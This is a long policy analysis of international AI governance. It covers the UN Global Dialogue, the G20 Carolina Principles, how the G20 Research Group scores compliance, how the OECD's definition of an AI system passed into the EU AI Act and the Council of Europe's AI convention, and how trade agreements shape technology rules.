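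The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary in their own names. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

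- AI offers benefits for development but also carries risks.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, and they come with no targets or dates. Disagreements were clearer in the consultations before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and "measurable progress" to back up existing commitments.

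The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States, which objects to a UN role in governing AI, sent only a working-level official to speak in Geneva. The panel and the Dialogue could therefore end or shrink soon after the Dialogue's second meeting.

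### What the Chapel Hill texts provide

None of the three documents that G20 ministers adopted at Chapel Hill provides for reports, reviews or a later meeting to discuss progress. No office or working group is responsible for tracking what governments do with the Carolina Principles.

In their joint statement, published by the G20, the ministers aim to "develop metrics" for trials of AI in public services and to track how the systems perform as more offices adopt them. If Brazil tried out a chatbot for tax questions, for example, its government would measure whether the chatbot helped taxpayers. But the ministers set no measure of whether Brazil had followed the principles' suggestions to simplify research grants or open a sandbox. The statement's workforce section expressly makes any knowledge sharing voluntary.

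The sovereignty clause does not explain this absence. Governments that answer the OECD's survey keep full authority over their AI policies and only report what those policies are. The G20 ministers could have asked each member for a two-page annual report without taking any decision away from a national government. They may have thought that even this would lead to unwelcome comparisons, or the hosts may have wanted a short text that everyone could accept.

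The rotating presidency makes the gap harder to fill later. The innovation group that negotiated the Carolina Principles belongs to the American presidency. The United Kingdom, which takes over for 2027, can keep it, change its subject or abolish it. Each change breaks up a set of officials who know one another and remember why they chose a particular phrase. Governments also have little reason to report on this year's principles, because next year's host may ask about something else.

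In *The United States' New G20 Priorities*, Mukherjee argues that reducing the G20 to four working groups, as the United States has done, might eventually produce more continuity. That could happen if later hosts keep the same four, but no rule requires it, and every host so far has wanted its own themes.

The G20 has previously kept work from depending on the current host's interests by giving it to permanent organisations. The Financial Stability Board has monitored financial rules for the G20 since the crisis of 2008–09. The World Bank manages the Pandemic Fund, which G20 governments helped to create after COVID-19 and which now has a portfolio of $7 billion, according to Mukherjee. At Miami, the leaders could ask the OECD to add a few questions about the Carolina Principles to its twice-yearly survey. Outside researchers will probably do some of the monitoring, since academics in Toronto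 already score how well members keep G20 commitments, but governments do not have to answer their questions.

### The five bodies compared

| Body | Who reports to whom | On what | How often | What follows silence or poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Governments to the OECD, and a committee to its Council | National AI policies and use of the Recommendation | Survey twice a year; Council report by May 2029, then at least every ten years | An incomplete database entry, with no penalty |
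| G7 | Companies and other organisations to the OECD | Their own management of AI risks | Yearly updates, by invitation | No listing for silence; nobody checks the content |
| UNESCO | Governments to UNESCO | Action on the Recommendation; readiness, if they volunteer | At regular intervals; assessments usually once | Breach of a treaty duty, but no penalty |
| UN | Scientists to governments | Evidence on AI, not each government's conduct | Yearly, with a review from late 2027 | Nothing, because governments have no report to file |
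| G20 | Nobody | Nothing under the Chapel Hill texts | Not at all, unless a presidency asks | Nothing |

### Whether reporting changes conduct

Supporters of reporting say that it changes behaviour before anyone reads the reports. Suppose a company has to describe how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the employee writing the answer learns from the engineers that nobody has tested the latest model. The managers would rather order a test than admit that publicly. Similarly, a ministry official may use an approaching UNESCO assessment to get money for a long-delayed data protection office. Once the reports are public, journalists and competitors can also compare them.

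This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The OECD can point to the rise in national AI strategies since 2017, but governments had many other reasons to write them, including commercial competition and the arrival of ChatGPT. China published its national AI plan in 2017, two years before the OECD's principles existed, and has never signed up to the Recommendation. A fair test would compare similar governments with and without a duty to report. None of the five bodies has published such a comparison for AI, and the UN panel concluded that evidence of the real-world effect of governance instruments in general "remains thin".

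Chile is a more encouraging case. In May 2024, after its readiness assessment, the government published an updated AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The timing suggests the assessment helped, but Chile was also the first country to finish one, which suggests its government was already keen to act.

Critics who dismiss reporting as paperwork also have good evidence. Most of the organisations that pledged a Hiroshima report in May had not produced one six months later, and nobody verified the reports that did arrive. The OECD counts policies without knowing whether they work. Reporting also takes staff time, which burdens small governments most. A ministry with three AI specialists may have one of them spend several weeks a year filling in questionnaires instead of inspecting a hospital's diagnostic software. Worse, a polished report can reassure the public about a company that deserves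 more suspicion.

Follow-up on a non-binding text can be strong. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, issues recommendations that are not legally binding, but it sends assessors from other countries to check how each government applies them, publishes the ratings and keeps a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat customers from the listed countries with more caution, so those countries lose business. Governments regularly change their laws to get off the list.

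None of the AI arrangements comes close to this. The OECD's survey and the Hiroshima reports mostly help governments and companies that already want to improve, by showing them what others do and giving their own staff a reason to ask questions. They put very little pressure on anyone else. The OECD could make some improvements with little effort, such as marking on its list which organisations had pledged a report and not delivered it, or asking every model developer for the number of serious incidents in the past year and checking a sample of the answers.

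Stricter checks could also drive participants away. A company that joins the Hiroshima process voluntarily can leave as soon as its report becomes embarrassing, and the OECD would then know less. The Financial Action Task Force avoids this problem because it can list a country whether or not that country cooperates. To do the same for AI, governments would have to let some body publish findings about those who refuse to take part, which they have not yet done.

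## Whether governments keep G20 commitments

Since the first leaders' summit in 2008, the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has published findings on how well governments keep their G20 commitments, whether or not those governments cooperate. The group has no official standing, so a bad score causes a government some embarrassment at most.

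The group's average compliance score for the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro was 70%. The score measures how closely governments' later conduct matched their commitments. It does not show that the commitments caused the conduct, and the group does not claim that they did.

### What counts as a commitment

The group follows the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which defines a commitment as a public, collective promise of future action that is politically binding and precise enough to measure. Coders identify commitments in a declaration mostly by their verbs. "Commit", "agree", "endorse" and "will" normally count, while "welcome", "note" and "urge" do not. "Support" depends on the context. A promise to support an institution's work counts, but support for an initiative's principles does not.

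Coders usually count a sentence with two distinct goals as two commitments, so a high count may only reflect the drafters' habit of listing several goals together. The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments in the Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, compared with 136 in an earlier draft and an average of 171 per summit. It judged most of them weak because they largely promised to continue what members were already doing.

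Under these rules, it is unclear whether the Carolina Principles count as commitments. The ministers "support" the principles, and that word alone would not be enough. But each group of principles begins with "We aim to", and the Toronto researchers scored a Rio promise on fertiliser shortages that used "aim to". Any of the 24 principles that is precise enough could therefore count.

The group mainly scores leaders' promises, so whether it scores the principles depends largely on the verb leaders choose in Miami. Coders could treat "endorse" as a commitment and assess it, but they would normally find nothing to score if leaders only "welcome" the principles, as in 2019.

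The sovereignty clause could also count as a commitment. The manual normally excludes "call on" because somebody else has to act, but it makes an exception for things that the members control, and here the ministers call on members themselves. A government could then receive the top score for preserving its sovereignty just by continuing to make its own technology policy.

### How the group reaches a score

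The researchers cannot assess every commitment, so they choose "priority commitments". They look for important commitments across a balance of subjects, and prefer those that a government can at least partly keep within a year and for which there is reliable information.

Analysts then collect evidence for two to five months, looking first at government publications, then at international organisations and major news outlets. They normally consider what a government did between one summit and the next. A new law or budget is stronger evidence than a speech repeating the promise, though the speech counts for something. Each member receives one of three scores:

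- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for failure, or for action against the commitment

Suppose 20 members promise to open a test site for delivery drones within a year. Twelve open one, six start building but do not finish, and two do nothing. The mean score is:

(12 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 2 × −1) ÷ 20 = 10 ÷ 20 = +0.5

The group converts a mean score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so the mean score of 0.5 here becomes 75%.

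Only 12 of the 20 members, or 60%, kept their promise, even though the average score was 75%. Ten full scores and ten partial ones would also produce 75%, as would 15 full scores and five failures. If all 20 members had started building and none had finished, the average would be 50%.

### The latest figures

The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scores 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made at Rio. The average score was +0.40, or 70%, up from 64% in an interim report that covered the period to the end of May 2025. The final report gives the end of its own period as 5 November in one passage and 20 August in another. Only one of the 13 commitments concerned digital technology.

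| Member | Average for the Rio commitments | Digital platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, European Union | 92% | Full |
| Japan, United Kingdom | 88% | Full |
| Australia, Canada, South Korea | 81% | Full |
| Italy | 81% | Partial |
| China, France, Germany | 77% | Full |
| Indonesia | 73% | Full |
| India, South Africa | 69% | Full |
| Türkiye | 65% | Partial |
| Mexico | 62% | Failure |
| African Union | 58% | Partial |
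| Saudi Arabia | 50% | Partial |
| Argentina, Russia | 42% | Partial |
| United States | 27% | Partial |

The Biden administration made the American promises in November 2024, and Donald Trump took office two months later. The United States failed on eight of the 13, including biodiversity and health systems, and earned full marks only on fertiliser and clean-energy supply chains. The average weights all members equally, so it does not reflect that the least compliant member has the largest economy.

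The digital commitment scored 79%, the sixth highest of the 13. Leaders had emphasised that online platforms need to be transparent and responsible, and had promised to "work with platforms" on this. In its chapter on the commitment, the G20 Research Group says a lack of regulation could harm citizens, so new rules for platforms presumably helped a government's score. Under the Carolina Principles, the same government would have to explain which gap in existing law those rules filled.

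At the 2023 New Delhi summit, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", according to the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). A government can keep that promise by sending officials to conferences, so full compliance would reveal very little about how the country governs AI at home.

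The G7 has a longer record on digital policy. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, reports average compliance of 74% with 22 commitments on digitalisation, a little below the G7's 78% across all subjects. The United Kingdom led with 90%, followed by the European Union with 88% and Canada with 86%. The yearly scores were 75% for 2018, 72% for 2019, 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024, and six related commitments from 2025 had reached 83% by December 2025. The 74% average looks too low beside these figures, since 72% is supposed to be the lowest yearly score. The G7 has fewer and richer members than the G20, so its scores are a poor guide to what India or Argentina will do.

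The Toronto researchers usually publish their final scores just before the next summit, so the Johannesburg results would come out shortly before the Miami meeting. In *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, Kirton (2025) ranked the summit 11th out of 20, but the group's early expectation was that members would deliver little. Very few of the commitments required members to report on progress.

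For comparison, the Global Governance Program cites research from Laval University on election promises in Canada. Four governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had kept an average of 33% of their promises after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. The G20's 70% within about a year is impressive by that standard, although politicians make election promises for a whole term and the G20 formula counts a partial score as 50%. The G20 promises may also have been easier to keep.

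### Whether high compliance is good news

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed this last objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so stronger punishments are needed to deter them. States that cannot arrange such punishments tend to choose shallow agreements, which they then keep. High compliance may therefore only show that governments promised little beyond what they would have done anyway.

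A promise that changes what a government does can score lower than one that changes nothing. Suppose Brazil already plans to open eight test sites for drones. If it promises eight and opens eight, it scores +1, although the promise had no effect. If it promises twelve and the promise leads it to open ten, it scores 0, although it now has two more sites than it would have had.

Downs and his colleagues criticised what they called the managerial school. Its best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their agreements, and that when they fail, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that change takes. In their view, clearer rules, reporting and technical help would do more good than punishment.

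Scholars who favour this view reply that a shallow agreement can become deeper. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, then later agreed to phase them out and set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. Negotiations can also change what governments want, so what they would have done anyway is not fixed. Supporters of Downs can answer that the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which is the kind of penalty they say a deep agreement needs.

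The Rio scores give some support to each side. Limited staff and money may well explain part of the African Union's 58%, but they cannot explain the 27% for the United States, which has more of both than any other member. A new American government disagreed with many of the promises. Technical help would not have changed its position, and the G20 had no penalty that might have done so.

John Kirton, who directs the research group, has tested whether governments comply better when they promise less. He classified G7 commitments as high or low in ambition and found that governments complied more with the ambitious ones. Compliance with commitments from the 1996 Lyon summit averaged 78% for the ambitious ones and 60% for the rest. For the 2025 Kananaskis summit, the interim figures in the manual are 78% and 35%. If correct, these results would be difficult for Downs to explain, since he would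 expect governments to break harder promises more often when nobody punishes them.

However, Kirton halved the scores of the less ambitious commitments to penalize their low ambition, so the 35% is not a compliance rate. Without the penalty, they averaged about 70%, which narrows the gap from 43 points to eight.

He also judged ambition largely by the verb, counting "promote" and "implement" as high and "continue" as low. But a government can promise to promote something it was about to promote anyway, so a bold verb does not show how much the government had to change, which was what interested Downs. Downs and his colleagues have the better argument about what a 70% average proves.

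### Selection, judgement and the missing comparison

The researchers assessed 13 of the Rio commitments, about 7% of the total. They chose commitments that members could start to keep within a year rather than a random sample, which probably raises the average score. The scoring also has a bias that lowers the average. A member scores −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find no relevant information, so a government that publishes little can score badly even if it did what it promised. The combined effect of the two biases is unknown.

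The scores also depend on judgement. The United States received a 0 on cutting greenhouse gases, although Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025. Argentina and Russia received −1. The analysts may have given the United States credit for what American states did, which the scoring rules allow, or for Biden's last two months in office. That would be defensible, but another analyst could reasonably have given it −1.

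On a list of 13 commitments, moving one score by one step changes a member's average by almost four points, which is the difference between France and Indonesia. Closing the gap between Brazil and the United States would take 17 such steps, so a few scoring errors could not explain it.

If most of the EU's G7 countries fail to write an EU directive into national law, the EU counts as only partially compliant, but it counts as fully compliant if it takes legal action against most of them. This scoring is a reasonable measure of the EU institutions' effort, but it is less useful for finding out whether the law is in force in a particular country, such as Italy.

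The Toronto group used to work with RANEPA, a Russian state academy, but the two teams have published separately since the 2023 summit. Where both have scored the same commitment, comparing their results can help show how much the score depends on the coder.

The missing comparison is a harder problem, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the summit's text. The group's rules do not require analysts to investigate this. A government can receive credit for fulfilling a commitment by chance, or for having done everything required before the summit and not reversing it. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024, nine months before the leaders in Rio called for transparent platforms. The EU probably deserves its full marks on that commitment, but they are not evidence that the Rio summit influenced the EU.

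Researchers have tried to solve this problem for treaties. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting ordinary foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most governments that accepted the rule were already prepared to follow it, and that the apparent effect shrank greatly once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

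Those researchers could compare countries that had accepted a rule with countries that had not. Every G20 member at the meeting supported the Carolina Principles on the same day. The only member that did not was South Africa, which was excluded, and one country is a poor comparison group. Countries outside the G20 with similar economies, such as Switzerland or Singapore, would be more useful, although they may also copy G20 texts.

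### A test for three Carolina principles

It is too early to say whether governments are following the Carolina Principles, let alone whether the text has influenced them, because few governments can change a law or grant programme in three months. But researchers can decide what to look for before they know the results. Three of the principles show how much harder some will be to assess than others.

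| Principle | What an observer could see | Situation before September 2026 | What would suggest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing results from stopped projects (I.7) | New grant conditions or a public database | Uncommon outside medical research | Members adopt such conditions and cite the principles, while similar non-members do not |
| Sandboxes and exemptions (II.1) | Sandboxes opened and rules relaxed | Already established in several members | A sandbox in a country that had neither one nor a plan for one |
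| New rules only for gaps (III.2) | New laws, though whether they duplicate old ones is a matter of opinion | Already official policy in some members | A government removes overlapping provisions from an existing draft and cites the principles |

The principle on publishing what was learned from stopped projects offers the best test because few governments were already following it. Medicine is the main exception. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results, even if a trial ends early. In a hypothetical case, Japan's research ministry might tell battery researchers in 2027 to publish what they had learned from abandoned projects. If its guidance cited the Carolina Principles and Japan had no earlier plan to do this, the principles would be a plausible cause. The case would be stronger if Canada and Indonesia, also G20 members, did the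 same within a year or two and Switzerland, a non-member, did not.

Sandboxes are much easier to count, but counting them would show little about the principles' influence. Britain already has one, and several EU countries will probably open theirs next year because the AI Act requires it. The EU could score +1 for them on the Toronto scale, and a newspaper could report that Europe was following the Carolina Principles. Researchers would learn more from members that did not already have a sandbox or a legal duty to create one.

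The principle on new regulation is the hardest to test. Researchers can list the technology laws a member passes, but a law's supporters and opponents often disagree about whether it fills a gap or repeats existing protections. Compliance is also hard to attribute to the G20. The United States could follow the principle for years because a 1993 executive order already requires its agencies to avoid duplicating other federal rules.

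A change to a draft law would be better evidence. In a hypothetical case, South Korea publishes an AI bill in June 2026 with its own rules on discrimination in lending, then deletes those rules in 2027 because banking law covers the subject. If the official explanation cited the Carolina Principles, the deletion would fit the ministers' stated aim of building policies "informed by" them.

Even when a government cites the G20, it may have acted for other reasons. The Korean government might have deleted the rules because its banks complained or because Washington threatened tariffs, and then quoted the G20 because it sounded better. To find out, researchers would need to interview the officials and check whether the principles came up before the decision or only in the press release. That would take too long for the Toronto group to do for 21 members and a dozen promises every year.

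The most urgent task is to record a baseline of each member's sandboxes, grant conditions and draft technology laws as of 1 September 2026, while the officials who know about them are still in their jobs. Britain would be well placed to ask for this when it takes over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's article in Global Governance Media's volume for the Miami summit is titled "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda", so his government evidently plans to keep AI on the agenda. If the Miami leaders turn the principles into a commitment, the first final compliance scores would probably appear shortly before the British summit.

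## How non-binding principles enter binding law

Non-binding wording becomes enforceable when it is written into a statute, treaty or contract. The best-documented case in AI is the OECD's definition of an "AI system". Governments agreed on it in 2019 in a non-binding recommendation, and most of the revised version is now in the EU's AI Act, where it helps determine which companies the Act covers.

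### How the OECD's definition spread

Any law on AI has to define which software it covers. A very broad definition would include ordinary spreadsheets, and companies could avoid a very narrow one by switching to another technique. Work on the OECD definition began in 2018, according to the OECD's *What is AI?*, and officials decided from the start to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself because a system is easier to make policy about.

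OECD countries revised their definition of an AI system in November 2023. Four months later, European negotiators finalised the EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention on AI within days of each other, and both binding texts used the revised definition, as Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) note in *Regulating AI from Europe*. The Framework Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU.

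| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |
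| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |

In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) writes that the definition is "drawn from" the OECD's revised version. The drafters chose it partly to harmonise terms, so that a country applying several texts on AI would not need a different definition for each.

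The evidence that the EU's AI Act drew on the OECD's definition of AI is less direct but still strong. *Recital 12*, an introductory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the European Commission, says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". It doesn't name any of them, but the definition's wording makes the OECD a fairly obvious source. The EU even kept a phrase about autonomy that the OECD had removed in 2023. The OECD said it removed the phrase because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time.

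The OECD also borrowed wording from drafts of the EU's AI Act. Its 2023 revision of the definition of AI added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover systems that write text or make images. The European Commission had already used that word in its 2021 proposal for the Act. The revision also used "infers", which was in EU governments' draft of December 2022, and "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", which were in the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. The OECD acknowledged that it changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international processes, and saw the revision as a timely chance to align with lawmaking in the EU and Japan. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the revised definition.

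Officials may have been discussing the same phrases at the OECD and in the EU, so it is hard to tell where each one originated. But the EU clearly did not just receive a finished definition from the OECD. Most EU countries are OECD members, and they could settle the wording there with the United States and Japan, which had no vote on the AI Act.

Identical words can still have different legal effects. The OECD describes its definition as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and leaves governments to narrow it. The EU narrowed it in the same recital by excluding software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". For example, if software that ranks job applicants learned its ranking from past hiring decisions, it infers how to produce its output, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply. If a manager wrote a fixed table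 of points for degrees and years of experience, the software probably falls outside the Act. The Council of Europe's explanatory report has almost the same phrase about human-written rules, so the two European texts are closer to each other than to the OECD's.

A definition is unusually easy for a government to borrow because it imposes no duties until a law attaches them. The EU had also decided to regulate AI before the OECD revised its text. The OECD supplied agreed wording, but the EU decided to make it binding.

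### Standards, trade agreements, contracts and national laws

Technical standards can carry principles into law in several steps. In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which adapts the OECD's definition of an AI system. In 2025 Texas passed an AI law that gives companies a good legal reason to follow NIST's companion guide on generative AI, though the guide remains voluntary. A company may have a defence if it substantially follows the guide and discovers a violation through its own review.

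Governments can also refer to principles in trade agreements. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. When these countries adopt frameworks for governing AI, they must "endeavour" to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. All four terms appear in the headings of the principles that the OECD and the G20 adopted in 2019. This is a treaty obligation, but a very weak one, because a government could probably meet it by reading the OECD principles and rejecting them for stated reasons.

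A public buyer can make a principle binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, without passing a law. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. New contracts must require compliance, and a supplier that fails to correct a breach may have to pay for its model's removal. These principles are American, but any G20 government could use the same method. Under the Carolina Principles, governments would buy new technologies early through "transparent, competitive, and innovation-friendly" procurement, and a ministry could turn those terms into tender rules.

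A binding law can repeat the wording of non-binding principles without citing them. A US law that took effect in January 2021 defines AI in almost exactly the OECD's 2019 wording, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", but does not mention the OECD. The British government wrote in its 2023 white paper on AI that its five principles for regulators built on the OECD's, but it did not put them into a statute at the time and asked existing regulators to apply them. A researcher who counted only citations would find the British white paper but miss the binding American law.

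The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the texts that its negotiators took into account or drew inspiration from, including the OECD Recommendation, UNESCO's Recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, but not the G20 AI Principles. The negotiators had little reason to consult the G20 principles separately, since the G20 had copied them from the OECD.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

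The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the main binding alternative to the G20, OECD and UNESCO texts. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States helped negotiate it, although they are not members of the Council.

Many of its subjects are familiar from the 2019 principles, such as transparency, accountability and reliability. The difference lies in the verbs. Under the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures on transparency and accountability. The duty on reliability is softer, since a party need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote it. A party must also:

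- give people affected by an AI system enough information to contest its decisions, where the system could significantly affect their human rights
- provide a way to complain to an authority
- identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium
- set up independent oversight with adequate powers and resources
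- report to the other parties within two years, and regularly after that

The word "maintain" gives governments a lot of discretion, because a country whose existing law already meets the treaty's requirements need not pass a new one. Some of the treaty's wording is also as soft as the G20's. For example, each party is "called upon to enable, as appropriate," the creation of controlled environments for testing AI. No court enforces the treaty. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with three to four months' notice.

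The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. This exemption depends on the purpose of the activity. A government can claim it when an intelligence service uses face recognition to find foreign spies, but not when the police use the same software to find shoplifters. The exemption is still wide, because each government will be the first to judge what its security requires.

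Governments disagreed most visibly over how the convention should treat private companies. Early drafts applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out, and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that negotiators removed both provisions in July 2023. Campaign groups blamed countries such as the United States for weakening the text. Stoyanova cautions that the influence of individual states is hard to document because their negotiating positions remain confidential.

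The final treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government must address the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. A private bank in Norway that uses AI to assess loans will therefore have to meet the same principles as a ministry. The explanatory report allows voluntary measures, so Ukraine could try to rely partly on these, which would leave companies there partly under non-binding rules.

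The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. Because the EU already had this law, ratifying the treaty takes little extra work and European companies will have few new duties. However, the EU's main way of carrying out the treaty therefore depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. By late October, the EU was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include five G20 members: Canada, the EU, Japan, the United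 Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Australia and Mexico took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect between three and four months after the fifth. A ratification by the EU would count only towards the five, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty binds nobody in December 2026, because it could not have taken effect before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the database's October record.

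Stoyanova suggests that the treaty could also matter through the European Court of Human Rights, which regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. That convention already binds all 46 Council members. If someone complained that a government had used an opaque AI system to cut off a benefit, the judges could use the new treaty's transparency principle to decide what the older convention requires. That could give the principles some effect in countries that never sign the treaty.

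### Citing principles against new rules

A non-binding text can also help to keep a rule out of law. In October 2022 Euractiv reported on an unofficial paper in which the US government asked for a narrower definition of AI in the EU's draft AI Act. It wanted a definition closer to the spirit of the OECD's, so that the Act would not cover simple systems based on hand-written rules. The US government could present this request as alignment with a text that most EU countries had already accepted, rather than as a foreign demand. The final Act excludes most of these simple systems, but the American paper may have made little difference, because several EU governments wanted the same thing.

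The Carolina Principles contain more material for this purpose than the OECD's definition. Suppose Brazil's Congress is debating a bill that would require a licence for AI tutoring software. An opponent could quote the principle on "relying on existing legal frameworks where possible" and argue that consumer and education law already protect pupils. The principle on the drawbacks of delay would support a second argument, that pupils lose months of help while officials process applications. The bill's supporters could reply that neither law requires anyone to check whether the software teaches correct facts, and that the principles allow Brazil to fill this gap. The opponent's quotations would be shorter, which is an advantage in a newspaper or a committee hearing.

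There is no well-documented case yet of a government, legislator or company citing the Carolina Principles against a particular bill. The September news reports cover praise and criticism of the text, but not its use in lawmaking. Someone may have cited it since in a lobbying letter or a response to a government consultation, which the international press would be unlikely to notice.

Before the Chapel Hill meeting, The Next Web predicted that a G20 consensus against international oversight would make European enforcement look like "an outlier rather than a template". The adopted text supports this prediction only weakly. It contains no consensus against international oversight, and the EU helped adopt it while the AI Act was in force. A country that wants to copy the Act can point out that the G20 ministers asked each member to write its own policies. The prediction may prove more accurate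 in countries that have not yet decided whether to regulate, because officials there who want to wait can now cite a text supported by China, the EU and the United States.

In 2010, the law professor Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack argued that soft and binding law often support each other, but that powerful states may use one to counter the other when they disagree. The Carolina Principles and the Framework Convention could become an example of such conflict, although it is still mild. The principles do not forbid governments from ratifying the treaty, and five G20 members have signed it.

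### Trade deals exert more pressure

A government can usually influence another country's technology rules more through a trade agreement than through a set of principles. For example, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bans rules that require companies to hand over their source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection.

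If Mexico required every AI developer to submit its source code before launching a product, the United States could ask a panel to rule that Mexico had broken the agreement. If Mexico lost and kept the rule, the United States could legally raise tariffs on Mexican goods. In December 2024, a panel ruled that Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn broke the agreement, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. Under the Carolina Principles, the United States could only criticize the source code rule.

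Some newer deals are more one-sided. In an October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and agreed to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. Malaysia had a strong reason to accept, since the United States was threatening higher tariffs on its exports. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. This weakened the threat, but American presidents have other tariff powers.

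A threat can change a country's policy even without a treaty clause. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. No G20 text on technology has produced a comparable response.

Binding clauses usually restrict the country that demands them as well as its partners. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposed World Trade Organization rules on data flows and source code, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The Carolina Principles impose no such restriction, so an American government could inspect the source code of every advanced model without breaking a promise to the G20.

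Negotiators can also use the two kinds of text together. An American trade negotiator who quotes the Chapel Hill ministers on data localization makes the request sound less purely American, though the tariffs on offer would still be the other country's main reason to agree.

### Whether soft law leads to treaties or replaces them

Optimists see non-binding texts as the first step towards treaties. In their view, governments get used to an idea while it commits them to little, find out which parts work, and then make those parts binding. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding text, and two treaties based largely on it took effect in 1976. In the 1980s, UN agencies wrote voluntary guidelines on telling countries about dangerous chemicals before exporting them. Governments turned that procedure into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998.

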